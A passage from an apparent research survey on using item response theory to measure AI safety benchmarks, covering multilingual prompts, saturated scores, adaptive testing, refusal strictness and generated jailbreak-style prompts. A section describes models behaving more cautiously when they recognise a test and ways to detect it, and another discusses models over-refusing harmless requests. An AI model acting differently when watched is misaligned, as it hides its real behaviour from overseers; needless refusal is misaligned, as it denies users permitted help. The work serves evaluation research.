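A request about hot-wiring a car without setting off the alarm accounts for seven of the 15 largest values of τ. The Bengali translation asks how to warm up a car, which hides the criminal purpose, and only 43% of replies to it were safe. But τ was also above 2.4 for this prompt in seven other languages, so the Bengali mistake can't fully explain the large values. The English wording may be unusually easy to recognize as harmful, which would make the prompt look harder in every other language because English is the reference. Across all prompts, translation quality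 explained only about 1% of the variation in τ.

Translation may also change a prompt's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates safe models from unsafe ones, and the formula doesn't allow for this. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) fitted item response models separately to translated versions of math and general-knowledge tests, using about 100 language models. It then measured how similar the item rankings were across languages, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. In the two-parameter model, agreement on the math questions was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination.

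These were tests of ability, but safety prompts probably have the same problem. One of Zhang and colleagues' own checks flagged the average anchor prompt for possible changes in discrimination in three of the nine other languages, and the other candidate prompts in more than five. If prompts discriminate less in Bengali than in English, translation narrows the differences between models. The safest models could then do worse in Bengali and the least safe ones better, even if no developer had trained for one language more than another. This might explain part of the contrast between Claude and Grok. It doesn't fit DeepSeek, which was among the safest models overall but was less safe in English than in any other language tested.

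### Predicting replies in a new language

Zhang and colleagues fitted the model to part of the data and tested its predictions on the rest. They used the same measure as the Parkinson's study, which here is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen safe reply above a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Data left out of the fit | Full model | Model without τ | Average for the same prompt and language | Average for the same model |
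|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth | 0.939 | 0.887 | 0.894 | 0.701 |
| One language | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 0.701 |
| One model family | 0.834 | 0.807 | 0.863 | 0.500 |

Including the prompt-specific terms clearly improves predictions for a random fifth of the data. However, a simple average for each prompt and language predicts better for a new family of models than the full model does, since the full model has no data on how safe the new family is.

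With a new language, the full model has no data on γ, δ or τ, so it has to use its estimates for the models and prompts from the other languages. The result of 0.875 suggests that much of this information carries over. The comparison with 0.500 is not very informative, because an average for the same prompt and language is useless when the language is missing. A fairer baseline would combine each model's average with each prompt's average in the other nine languages, but the researchers didn't include one.

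The measure also depends only on the order of the predictions. If every prediction were 20 points too high, the measure would still be 0.875. A developer adding an eleventh language could probably predict which prompts its model would fail on most often, but would have to test some of them in that language to find out the failure rate.

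## Item response models fitted to saturated safety benchmarks

When nearly every reply on a benchmark is safe, an item response model has few failures to learn from. Spagliardi and colleagues report that theirs can still separate AI models with almost identical safety scores. They fitted the two-parameter model to six benchmarks, each with results from 29 to 82 AI models. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 prompts from people trying to provoke harmful replies, 67 of the 77 models scored above 95%. The estimated latent levels of those 67 range from 1.19 to 6.06, and models scoring 95.7% and 99.9% can be nearly five units apart.

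### Checking the spread against the counts

On 1,000 prompts, a score of 95.7% means 43 unsafe replies and a score of 99.9% means one. Two equally safe models would produce a split as lopsided as 43 to 1 less than once in a billion comparisons, so the difference is real unless the judge treated the two models differently.

But the counts show this without an item response model. Converting the two scores to logits gives 3.1 and 6.9, a difference of 3.8. The latent levels also rank the models almost exactly as the safety scores do, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97 on every benchmark. Most of the information the item response model recovers near the ceiling was already in the scores, but the percentage scale had compressed it into a few points.

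A model with a true unsafe rate of 0.1% has a 37% chance of giving no unsafe replies to 1,000 prompts and the same chance of giving exactly one, so its result could easily change from one to none between runs.

As scores approach 100%, smaller benchmarks stop distinguishing between models sooner. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 prompts, so a score from 95% to 100% means zero to five failures. When two equally safe models fail five times between them, all five failures fall on the same model about 6% of the time, so even the widest gap in that range could be due to chance. HarmBench has 400 prompts and 19 models between 95% and 100%. The top and bottom models in that group probably differ, since they could be as many as 20 failures apart, but most models adjacent in the ranking do not differ reliably. The other three benchmarks (AIR-Bench 2024, SafetyBench and the biology part of WMDP) had no models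 above 95%, so they provide little evidence about ceiling effects.

### How the prior sets the highest levels

To get finite levels for perfect records, Spagliardi and colleagues use a prior, an advance assumption that levels follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimate is the level that best balances the prior against the replies, which is the solution of

θ = Σ aⱼ(xⱼ − Pⱼ)

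Here xⱼ is 1 if the reply to prompt j was safe and 0 if it was unsafe, and Pⱼ is the chance of a safe reply at level θ. If every reply was safe and every a = 1, the right-hand side is the expected number of unsafe replies at level θ, so the estimate is the value of θ that equals this number.

The table shows the formula's results for 1,000 prompts with a = 1 and b = 0, first with the original prior and then with one twice as wide.

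| Unsafe replies | Logit of the score | Estimate, prior SD 1 | Estimate, prior SD 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 3.10 | 3.03 | 3.08 |
| 1 | 6.91 | 5.09 | 5.99 |
| 0 | infinite | 5.25 | 6.43 |

With 43 failures, the choice of prior hardly affects the estimate. With one failure, the narrower prior lowers the estimate by 1.8 logits. With no failures, widening the prior raises the estimate by 1.2 logits, although no reply has changed. Under the narrower prior, the estimates for one failure and no failures differ by 0.15 logits, well within the standard error of about 0.4 on each.

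If a model goes from a perfect score to 43 failures during fine-tuning, the estimated loss of safety is 2.2 logits with one prior and 3.4 with the other. Both estimates correctly show that safety fell, but the estimated size of the fall depends on the prior, which is an assumption about models that the test can't verify. The estimate depends on a similar assumption when a tester subtracts half a point from a perfect score.

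The bell curve also fits these models poorly. It would put 12% of them above 1.19, but at least 87% were there. It pulls the estimates for the safest models down toward the middle, where there are few models, so the upper end of the reported range could well be too low.

The two-parameter model also accounts for which prompts a model failed, but a saturated test provides very few failures from which to estimate each prompt's discrimination. If the average model fails 2% of prompts, a typical prompt has only one or two failures among 77 models.

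### Few models and thousands of prompts

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used more models, collecting replies from 192 of them to 5,255 prompts in eight benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, but one tests truthfulness and another, OR-Bench-Hard, tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. After they removed prompts without valid answers and prompts on which every model did the same thing, 5,067 remained.

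Prompts on which all models agree cause a problem similar to that of a perfect score. If every model responds safely to a prompt, the fit keeps improving as the prompt's estimated difficulty drops toward minus infinity. Adding deliberately damaged models to the group would give many of these prompts finite difficulty estimates, making them usable for measuring degradation.

A prompt can also divide the models perfectly, with every model above some level safe and every model below it unsafe. The fit then keeps improving however large the discrimination gets. This is much more likely with fewer than 200 models than with the thousands of people who usually take part in calibrating a school test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore put priors on the prompts' parameters too, a form of regularization that discourages extreme values.

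To test the effect of regularization, they split the models into two halves, used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating prompts, and refitted those prompts on the other half. Without regularization, the prompts kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, compared with 68% and 76% with regularization. An unregularized fit would mostly have selected prompts that looked discriminating by chance, and an adaptive test would then have relied on them heavily.

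The small number of AI models also weakens Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' case for rejecting lower and upper limits on the prompts' curves (called guessing and slip terms). Adding a guessing term improved the fit only on HarmBench, possibly because the judge was lenient on some prompts. On several benchmarks, the item response model with both terms fitted worse than the one with guessing alone. That can't happen if the software has found the best fit, because the larger model includes the smaller one. The software had to estimate up to about 5,000 parameters from around 170 AI models and failed, so the result doesn't rule out false ceilings or floors.

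Even the choice of a two-parameter model over a one-parameter model depends on the criterion. The one-parameter model, which assumes equal discrimination across items, scored better on seven of the eight benchmarks under BIC, a measure that penalizes extra parameters heavily. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use the two-parameter model anyway because the fitted discriminations differ by roughly a factor of ten within each benchmark. That seems reasonable, since every other test they ran supported unequal discrimination.

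### Adaptive testing, step by step

Once the prompts have known difficulties and discriminations, a tester can choose them one at a time to suit the model. An adaptive test starts from a guess about the model's level, usually 0. It then repeats four steps:

1. Find the unused prompt with the most information at the current estimate.
2. Give the model that prompt and judge the reply.
3. Estimate the level again from all the replies so far.
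4. Stop if the test has reached its planned length or the standard error is small enough.

Suppose every prompt has a = 1, so the most informative prompt is the one whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate. The test begins with a prompt at b = 0. The model replies safely, which raises the estimate to 0.40 under the same bell-curve prior as before. The next prompt has b = 0.40, and another safe reply raises the estimate to 0.74. The model fails the next prompt, at b = 0.74, and the estimate drops to 0.45. The steps become smaller as replies accumulate.

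Spagliardi and colleagues measured how many prompts an adaptive test needs before its ranking of ten held-out models reaches a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full benchmark's ranking. They averaged the results over 70 to 100 random choices of the ten models.

| Benchmark | Prompts in full | Adaptive prompts needed | Rank correlation with the same number of random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
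| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | more than 3,000 | 0.97 |

Adaptive selection reduces the number of prompts needed by 99.9% on AIR-Bench and by 80% to 95% on the next three. On HarmBench, random selection did just as well as adaptive selection. On SafetyBench, adaptive selection reached only 0.82 with 3,000 prompts, while random selection reached 0.90 with about 556. A fixed selection spread evenly over four bands of difficulty reached 0.91 with 3,000 prompts, so the adaptive test may have been drawing on too narrow a part of the benchmark.

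Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found similar savings on their own data. Using about ten adaptively selected prompts, they estimated full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than with ten random prompts, and cut the cost of evaluation by 97% to 99%. At 25 prompts, the reduction in error shrank to between 4% and 21%. At 50 prompts, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks. The two papers have conflicting findings on whether adaptive selection helps on HarmBench, but they used different models and measures of success.

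Ranking a varied group of models is easier than detecting a change in one of them. Ten perfectly matched prompts with a = 1 give a test information of 2.5 and a standard error of 0.63 logits. The difference between two such tests has a standard error of 0.89, so a loss of one logit between two checkpoints would often go unnoticed. More discriminating prompts would help, but tracking a decline takes more than the ten prompts that are enough for a leaderboard.

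### Why adaptive testing can't raise a ceiling

An adaptive test can skip the easy prompts, but it can only choose from the prompts in the benchmark, and these may all be far below the model's level. Suppose the hardest prompts have b = 2 and a = 1, and a model falls from θ = 8 to θ = 6. The test moves quickly to the hardest prompts, but the model's chance of replying safely to each one drops only from 99.8% to 98.2%. With 20 of these prompts, the model gets a perfect score 95% of the time before the fall and 70% of the time after it, so most testers would see no change.

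A benchmark can also contain prompts that are hard enough but whose difficulty nobody has measured. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) developed the adaptive method that Spagliardi and colleagues used. They point out that questions no model in the calibration group answered correctly all get the same maximum difficulty. A stronger new model soon reaches those questions, but their estimated difficulties don't show which are harder. The same would happen with safety prompts that every earlier model had failed. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the item parameters regularly, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that future models will need their own calibration.

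### Following one model through training

Hofmann and colleagues tested their method on a series of measurements of the same model, which is closer to the problem of degradation. They evaluated 61 to 94 public checkpoints (copies saved during training) of each of six language models on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. They had calibrated the questions on 102 other models.

In one result, estimating a model's latent level seems to recover a trend that accuracy hides. Over the last 30% of training, the accuracy of the model OLMo2-7B on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fluctuated around the same high level, while its latent level, estimated from 500 adaptively chosen questions, kept rising to the end. Over the whole run, the rank correlation with training time was 0.91 for accuracy on random questions and 0.99 for the adaptive latent level.

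The researchers also separated the effects of the latent scale and of choosing questions. The table gives the rank correlation with training time, averaged across models and benchmarks.

| Method | 10 questions | 100 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, accuracy | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Random questions, latent level | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Adaptive questions, latent level | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

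With ten questions, nearly all of the gain comes from choosing better questions. With 500, most of it comes from the latent scale, because a random sample that large already includes many informative questions. The adaptive test also gave steadier curves. With 100 questions, its scores moved less than a third as much between checkpoints, relative to the overall change, as plain accuracy on random questions did.

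The number of questions needed to reach a given precision rose from about 20 at the start of training to more than 80 midway. A tester who fixes the number in advance will measure some stages of training more precisely than others, and could mistake measurement noise for instability in the model.

A steadily rising curve is good evidence only if the model was really improving. This is usually a safe assumption for general abilities during training, but Hofmann and colleagues found an exception. Amber-6.7B became less truthful as it trained, and its accuracy on the TruthfulQA benchmark fell. But when the researchers fitted one latent trait to all six benchmarks together, the model's estimated level on TruthfulQA rose, because the fit gave most weight to the TruthfulQA questions that followed the general trend of improvement. They went back to fitting each benchmark separately.

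### Is safety one trait or several?

The same mistake could occur with safety benchmarks if safety consists of several traits. In the multilingual study, Zhang and colleagues concluded that safety is mainly one trait. They used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could explain why results on different prompts rise and fall together. On MultiJail, the strongest factor was 7.4 times as strong as the next, well above the ratio of 3 they required to treat the data as one trait. On XSafety, the ratio was only 3.3, which they called borderline.

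Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reached a different answer. In their data, one factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They settled on three:

- Refusal strictness covers HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a benchmark of harmful requests in unusual literary styles. OR-Bench-Hard belongs to the same factor with the opposite sign, because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.
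- Truthfulness covers TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, and it is almost unrelated to refusal strictness.
- Contextual harm covers AdvBench and a set of health questions. It has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

The case for contextual harm as a separate trait is the weakest. Some of the researchers' criteria supported two factors, and their only firm conclusion is that there are "at least two". A simpler explanation is that this factor could reflect how the benchmarks were scored. AdvBench and the health questions are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by searching replies for set phrases, so models that word their refusals unusually would do badly on both, however well they handle harm in context. Scoring all eight benchmarks with the same judge would test this.

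Most of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of benchmarks. MultiJail consists almost entirely of harmful requests, and a single tendency to refuse may well account for most of the variation on those. Other differences can appear when a study also includes harmless requests and factual questions. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit AI research institute Ai2, supports this reading. Ai2 fitted a model with several traits to 16 safety and reasoning benchmarks and found two main dimensions, which it identifies as safety and general reasoning. It cautions that another set of benchmarks could produce other dimensions.

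Ai2 also found that scores on some safety benchmarks mostly follow reasoning ability. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated at 0.85 with reasoning and almost not at all with safety. Scores on WMDP correlated at −0.89 with reasoning, because models score higher on WMDP when they don't know dangerous facts. A model that lost general knowledge during fine-tuning would therefore probably look safer on WMDP, even if it was also refusing fewer harmful requests. Averaging WMDP with a refusal benchmark could then show no change, because two large changes could offset each other.

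### When a model refuses more of everything

If a set of harmful requests mainly measures strictness, a model can raise its score by refusing more requests of every kind. The table shows an invented model before and after two possible changes. The last column is the difference, in logits, between the model's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, which measures how well it tells them apart.

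| Model | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Separation in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 10% | 4.4 |
| Stricter | 97% | 28% | 4.4 |
| Stricter, with worse judgment | 97% | 60% | 3.1 |

On a test with only harmful requests, both changed models improve from 90% to 97%, or 1.3 logits. The first refuses more readily but is no better at recognizing harm. The second has become worse at recognizing harm, but its score still rises because it is stricter. If later training removed that strictness, so that the second model refused harmless requests as often as the original did, it would refuse fewer harmful ones than the original.

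Someone concerned only with preventing harm might still reasonably prefer either changed model to the original, since both help fewer people with harmful requests. But a developer is unlikely to keep a product that refuses 60% of harmless requests, so the gain may not last.

Harmless prompts also help to expose faulty judges. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes a study of requests disguised in codes. When the researchers gave four models ordinary harmless prompts, their judge labeled 61% to 70% of the replies as successful attacks. On harmful prompts, its attack success rate was within a percentage point of 100% minus the refusal rate. The judge was detecting whether the model had answered at all, which a test with only harmful prompts could not have revealed.

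Combining the two kinds of prompt into one average brings back the problem. A stricter model gains on HarmBench and loses on OR-Bench-Hard, so its average may hardly move. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that 25 adaptive prompts recovered the ranking on a plain average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with a correlation of 0.79. When they reversed the sign of OR-Bench-Hard so that all three measured strictness, the correlation rose to 0.96. The reversed average is easier to measure, but refusing harmless requests raises a model's score. Reporting the two rates separately avoids both problems.

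### Models that know they are taking a test

A model's measured level can also change because it behaves differently in tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues simulated this on 196 HarmBench prompts by adding instructions that told the model it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs the instructions applied to every prompt, and in others only to one category of harm or only when a trigger phrase appeared.

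When the instructions applied to every prompt, the estimated level rose by a median of 1.69 logits and by as much as 3.94. A rise of 1.69 would take a safety score from 80% to about 96% on prompts with a = 1. With the selective instructions, the median rises were only 0.24 to 0.35 logits.

The researchers tried two ways to catch these changes. One flags improbable patterns of replies, such as failures on easy prompts from a model that passes hard ones. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, it caught 90% to 97% of the selective runs but only 35% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout. A model that becomes more cautious on every prompt produces the same kind of pattern as a safer model.

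The other method compares the model's current level with an earlier estimate, made when the model was behaving normally. The tester estimates the current level from 40 prompts and flags any change larger than the smallest gap that 40 prompts can reliably detect at that level. This caught 84% of the runs in which the model was cautious on every prompt. The method needs prompts whose difficulty, b, is near the model's level, θ. A model that rises from θ = 5 to θ = 6.7 on prompts with b = 0 would most likely give 40 safe replies both times.

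The rise of 1.69 logits doesn't measure the effect of awareness alone, because the instructions also included a request for caution. Studies of awareness without such a request mostly find smaller effects. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports how refusals changed when researchers kept or removed a sentence in a model's reasoning that raised the possibility that it might be a test. After accounting for similar remarks later in the reasoning, keeping the sentence raised refusals by 3.9 percentage points if it described a safety test and by 0.8 points, which could be due to chance, if it described a test of ability. At a refusal rate of about 75%, 3.9 points is only 0.2 logits.

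Deleting a model's remark that it is being tested doesn't remove whatever led the model to write it. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) instead held fixed the activity of 5,000 internal units linked to these remarks in QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. The remarks almost disappeared and refusals fell, even in replies that would not have contained a remark. The text of the remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals. About half came from the same units acting directly on refusal, so such an experiment can overstate how much awareness itself matters.

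Other results are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness (2026)* cites earlier work in which changing a model's internal sense of being tested shifted its safety behavior, but the size and direction of the shift varied between models. It also cites a study of open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing remarks about testing had at most small effects.

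Even a modest effect could distort a trend if awareness of being tested grows over the same period, and there is some evidence that it does. Feng and colleagues compared three successive training stages of OLMo 3, a family of open models from Ai2. Remarks about being tested were about equally common after the first two stages and much more common after the last, which used reinforcement learning. Anthropic's audits also found more of this awareness in Mythos 5.2 than in the model before it.

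An item response model can't correct for a trend toward greater caution in tests. If an AI model's ordinary behavior became less safe by one logit over several checkpoints while its caution in tests added one logit, its safety scores would stay flat and the 40-item comparison would find no shift. A better item response model would only estimate the same unchanged level more precisely.

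## A test that generates items at a model's limit

An adaptive test can choose only among existing prompts, so it becomes uninformative once a model is far above or below all of them. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation writes new prompts when that happens and adds them to the same scale. Wang and colleagues present the method in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*.

Earlier systems also generated test items. *Raising the Bar* (2024) describes a generator that learns from items beyond its current difficulty limit, and *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) describes one that aims for a chosen difficulty. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation measures the difficulty of each new item by giving it to a fixed group of reference models.

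### Building the scale and placing a model on it

The group consists of nine open-weight models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. For the test of harmful requests, Wang and colleagues took plain requests from existing benchmarks and had a language model reword them with up to three techniques from a published collection. Each technique reframes a request to make refusal less likely while keeping its aim. About a quarter of the 500 resulting prompts use no technique.

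Each reference model answers each prompt 40 times, and another language model judges whether each reply gives practical help with the harmful goal. To save money, the test drops a prompt after 14 replies per model if every model has been either always safe or always unsafe. Forty replies give a rate rather than a single pass or fail, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points when the rate is near 50%. The researchers kept the 293 prompts on which at least one reference model responded safely between 20% and 80% of the time, and fitted the Rasch model to them. The reference models' levels ranged from −0.76 to +1.05 logits, a span of only 1.8.

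A new model then takes an adaptive test on this bank of prompts, whose difficulties stay fixed. The test starts with five prompts spread across the range and stops once the model's estimated level settles, or after about 50 prompts. If the estimate stays more than half a logit outside the reference range, the search for new prompts begins.

### Searching for the halfway point

For each candidate prompt, the search estimates p, the share of the new model's replies that are safe, and assigns a reward:

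r = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

The reward is 1 if half the replies are safe and 0 if all or none are. The table compares this reward with the test information from 40 replies to one prompt with a = 1. That information is 40·p(1 − p), which is also highest when p is one half.

| Safe replies | Reward | Test information | Standard error of θ (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 10.0 | 0.32 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 6.4 | 0.40 |
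| 95% | 0.10 | 1.9 | 0.73 |
| 99% | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.59 |

The search stops after 1,000 attempts or once it has 50 usable prompts. It favors requests and techniques that have earned high rewards, and it tends to add techniques after a prompt that was too easy and remove them after one that was too hard. A program that looks for successful attacks would instead keep prompts that the model always fails, which show that the model's level is below their difficulty but not how far below.

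A safe rate of 50% shows that a prompt's difficulty equals the model's level, but not the value of either. So the nine reference models also answer each new prompt 40 times, which takes 18,000 replies for 50 prompts. Because the reference models' levels are already known, their replies determine the difficulties of the new prompts, and the new model's level follows from those.

### Three models above the range

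Wang and colleagues tried the method on five models whose developers had no model in the reference group. On harmful requests, three were above the reference range. The table gives their estimated levels from the adaptive test and from the full bank of 293 prompts, before and after the search added about 50 new prompts.

| Model | Adaptive test | Full bank | Adaptive test with new prompts | Full bank with new prompts |
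|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1R-7B | +4.91 | +3.60 | +3.12 | +3.28 |
| phi-4 | +2.76 | +2.19 | +2.80 | +2.26 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | +2.11 | +1.78 | +2.01 | +1.79 |

Falcon is at least two logits above the safest reference model in all four readings, so its position above the group is well supported, but the size of the gap is much less certain. On a prompt with b = 1, a model at +4.91 would give unsafe replies about 2% of the time and a model at +3.12 about 11% of the time.

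Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between Falcon's first two readings. If the Rasch model holds, the hardest prompts in the bank have a difficulty of about 2.4, because the safest reference model responds safely to them only 20% of the time. Falcon would respond safely to such a prompt 92% of the time at a reading of +4.91 and 76% at +3.60, and 40 replies to each of many prompts are easily enough to tell those rates apart.

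More likely, the adaptive test went wrong because it relied on the hardest prompts. Some prompts look hardest only because of quirks in the nine reference models, and a new model without those quirks scores too high for handling them. The adaptive test gave all three models in the table higher readings than the full bank did. The gaps averaged 0.74 logits, compared with 0.13 for the two models inside the range.

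The new prompts reduced Falcon's gap from 1.31 logits to 0.16. The two later readings agree partly because they use the same new prompts. Phi-4's gap went only from 0.57 to 0.54. The published standard errors for phi-4's later readings are 0.03 and 0.05 logits, far too small to explain that gap. These errors are based on the assumptions that the Rasch model is correct and that the difficulties of the prompts are known exactly.

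Anyone tracking a decline has to use the same method of measurement throughout. If a tester recorded Falcon's starting level as +4.91 and later measured it with the new prompts included, they would report a loss of 1.8 logits even if the model hadn't changed.

The adaptive test can also place an out-of-range model inside the range. In a separate test of whether models stick to a correct answer under pressure, the reference range ended at +2.18. Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored +1.78 on the adaptive test, inside the range, but +3.13 on the full bank. In ordinary use, the adaptive score would not have started a search.

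### Reference models at their own floor

A prompt hard enough to test Falcon is too hard for the reference models. At a difficulty of 3.3, the safest reference model would respond safely about 10% of the time and the least safe about 2%. The difficulty estimate for such a prompt therefore depends on roughly 15 safe replies out of 360, about a third of them from one model. The researchers dropped three of Falcon's 50 new prompts, probably among the hardest, because the reference models' replies were too one-sided to use.

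Judge error matters most in this situation. Suppose the judge labels 4% of unsafe replies as safe. A reference model at θ = 0 that responds safely to one of these prompts 3.6% of the time would appear to do so 7.4% of the time. The prompt would look about 0.8 logits easier than it is, which would lower Falcon's estimated level. Constant error rates distort logits most when the rate of safe replies is near 0% or 100%, whereas Wang and colleagues expect a biased judge to shift all the results by the same number of logits.

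The instructions also tell the judge to count off-topic replies as safe, so a weak model that misunderstands a complicated prompt can pass by accident. The data offer slight evidence of this. When the researchers held back a tenth of the results and predicted them, adding a lower limit to each prompt's curve improved the predictions for harmful requests but not for the other three tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues likewise found that a lower limit helped only on HarmBench, which supplies some of the plain requests used here.

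The safest reference model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has the most influence on the difficulty of hard prompts, but 23% of its replies to harmful requests hit the length limit. Wang and colleagues trace this to a fault that fills the text with stacked accent marks. The judge labeled the cut-off replies safe much less often than complete ones. The fault could have changed the model's safe rate by as much as 10 points.

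These difficulties would be worse for a frontier model. If its level were 6, the nine reference models would together give about one safe reply in 360 to a prompt at its limit. The scale would probably have to be extended that far in steps, by adding models such as Falcon to the reference group once their levels are known.

### Does the search find the right prompts?

To check the search, Wang and colleagues ran it on each reference model. They then used the fitted scale to predict how often each model would respond safely to the prompts the search had found for it. If the search and the scale are consistent, the average prediction should be 50%.

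Safer models received harder prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.90. For seven of the nine models, the average prediction for harmful requests was between 47% and 63%, but it was 71% for Mistral-Nemo-12B and 83% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The search had selected prompts that each of these two models handled safely about half the time, so both were failing on prompts that were predicted to be fairly easy for them.

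Predictions for individual prompts were less accurate. The typical error (root mean square) ranged from 16 to 34 percentage points across the nine models, while sampling noise alone would produce about 8 points. A prompt's estimated difficulty therefore only roughly predicts how any one model will respond to it.

The average prediction for harmful requests was above 50% for eight of the nine models, possibly because of how the search selects prompts. When a model handles most candidates safely, the ones it fails half the time will include many that hit its particular weaknesses. Other models handle those prompts safely more often, so the prompts are rated as easier on the scale. This explanation also fits the tests of instruction following and resistance to pressure. On those tests, the reference models passed only a little over 40% of the bank's items, and the average prediction was below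 50% once the researchers left each model's own replies out of the calibration.

Choosing prompts this way could hide a decline in safety. Like a test built from an older model's failures, prompts found at the limit of one version would probably give the next version a better score, even if it is no safer.

### Are harder prompts a test of the same thing?

The method assumes that rewording a request changes only its difficulty. If resisting reworded requests is partly a separate skill, the new prompts measure something slightly different from the original ones, and a model's level above the old range reflects both skills.

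Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) provide the most relevant evidence in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. They analyzed how 81 models responded to 398 HarmBench prompts. Of the prompts, 199 are direct requests, 99 place the request in a longer scenario, and 100 ask for copyrighted text. An item response model with a separate trait for each prompt type predicted held-out results better than any single-trait model they tried.

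The traits for direct requests and scenarios had a correlation of 0.785, so a model's level on direct requests accounts for about 62% of the variation in its level on scenarios. Memorization could explain why the copyright prompts differ from the others, so Stewart and colleagues removed them and compared the other two types again. Using two traits still gave slightly better predictions than using one in all five splits of the data, but they caution that this doesn't establish two distinct traits. The scenarios also contain different requests from the direct prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewording.

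They also compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall level and found 13 prompts on which the two developers' models still differed. When they matched models separately within each type of prompt, only one such prompt remained. This may be because developers put different amounts of effort into defending against different types of attack. A single scale would then misplace a model whose developer had concentrated on one type.

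Rewording a request as a jailbreak doesn't make it harder for every system to handle safely. Maple and colleagues call ordinary safety and resistance to jailbreaks "related but separate", and three of their eight systems gave fewer unsafe replies to jailbreak prompts than to plain ones. Judge error could explain this, but those systems may also have learned to recognize the style of a jailbreak. The Rasch model can't account for such systems, because it assumes that prompts have the same order of difficulty for every system.

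Wang and colleagues' checks are inconclusive. Leaving out one reference model barely changed the order of the prompts by difficulty, but the difficulties typically moved by 0.115 logits, compared with about 0.035 expected from sampling noise alone. This suggests that the Rasch model omits something, possibly a second trait. A two-trait statistical model predicted held-back replies far worse than the Rasch model did, but nine reference models are too few to estimate a second trait for hundreds of prompts.

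The existing data would allow a more direct test. About a quarter of the original 500 prompts use no rewording techniques, so a researcher could estimate each model's level once from those prompts and once from the reworded ones. If rewording only adds difficulty, the two estimates should agree for every model, within measurement error.

Falcon's high level on harmful requests may also partly reflect strictness. On harmless requests that look harmful, its level was lower than that of all nine reference models, at −2.20 on the full bank. Among the reference models, Qwen3-30B-A3B shows the same pattern, with the highest level on harmful requests and the lowest on harmless ones. Both results fit the refusal strictness factor that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found.

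### Following a model downward

Wang and colleagues extended a scale below its range only once, for Falcon on harmless requests. The reference models ranged from −1.27 to +0.81, while Falcon scored −1.81 on the adaptive test and −2.20 on the full bank. With 48 new prompts, its scores were −2.34 and −2.22, so the gap shrank from 0.39 logits to 0.12. The search can therefore work downward, at least over a short distance. It begins only when the adaptive score is below −1.77, so Falcon's initial score barely triggered it.

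This case is a poor stand-in for a model that is losing its safety. Falcon was low on this scale because it handled harmless requests badly, while a model that stops refusing requests would probably move up it. Falcon was also less than one logit below the range, so the reference models could still provide useful information about the new prompts.

On harmful requests, the search would soon run out of easier prompts. Its techniques only add difficulty, so the easiest prompts it can produce are its 875 plain requests. One fine-tuned model in the earlier experiments had a safety score of 6% on AdvBench, which supplies 360 of those requests. For a model like that, the search couldn't create requests that the model still refused about half the time, so it would have to find 50 among the ones it already has.

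A second set of techniques that make refusal easier might solve this. For example, the test could state the harmful purpose outright or start the model's reply with an apology, which restored many refusals in the fine-tuned Llama models. But healthy reference models would respond safely to such prompts almost every time. At a difficulty of −4, even the least safe of the nine would do so 96% of the time. The reference group would therefore also need some deliberately damaged models.

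The existing results give another reason for caution, because the search and the scale disagreed most for Mistral-Nemo and the DeepSeek model, which were among the three least safe reference models on harmful requests. For the DeepSeek model, the prompts that the search found would suggest a level about 1.6 logits lower than the fitted scale did. Fine-tuning could produce larger disagreements if it weakens refusals on some subjects more than others, because the prompts would then no longer have the same order of difficulty as they do for healthy models. Testing this would require giving the same bank of prompts to copies of one model saved at several points during fine-tuning, which Wang and colleagues did not do.

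## Designing a safety test set for the whole range

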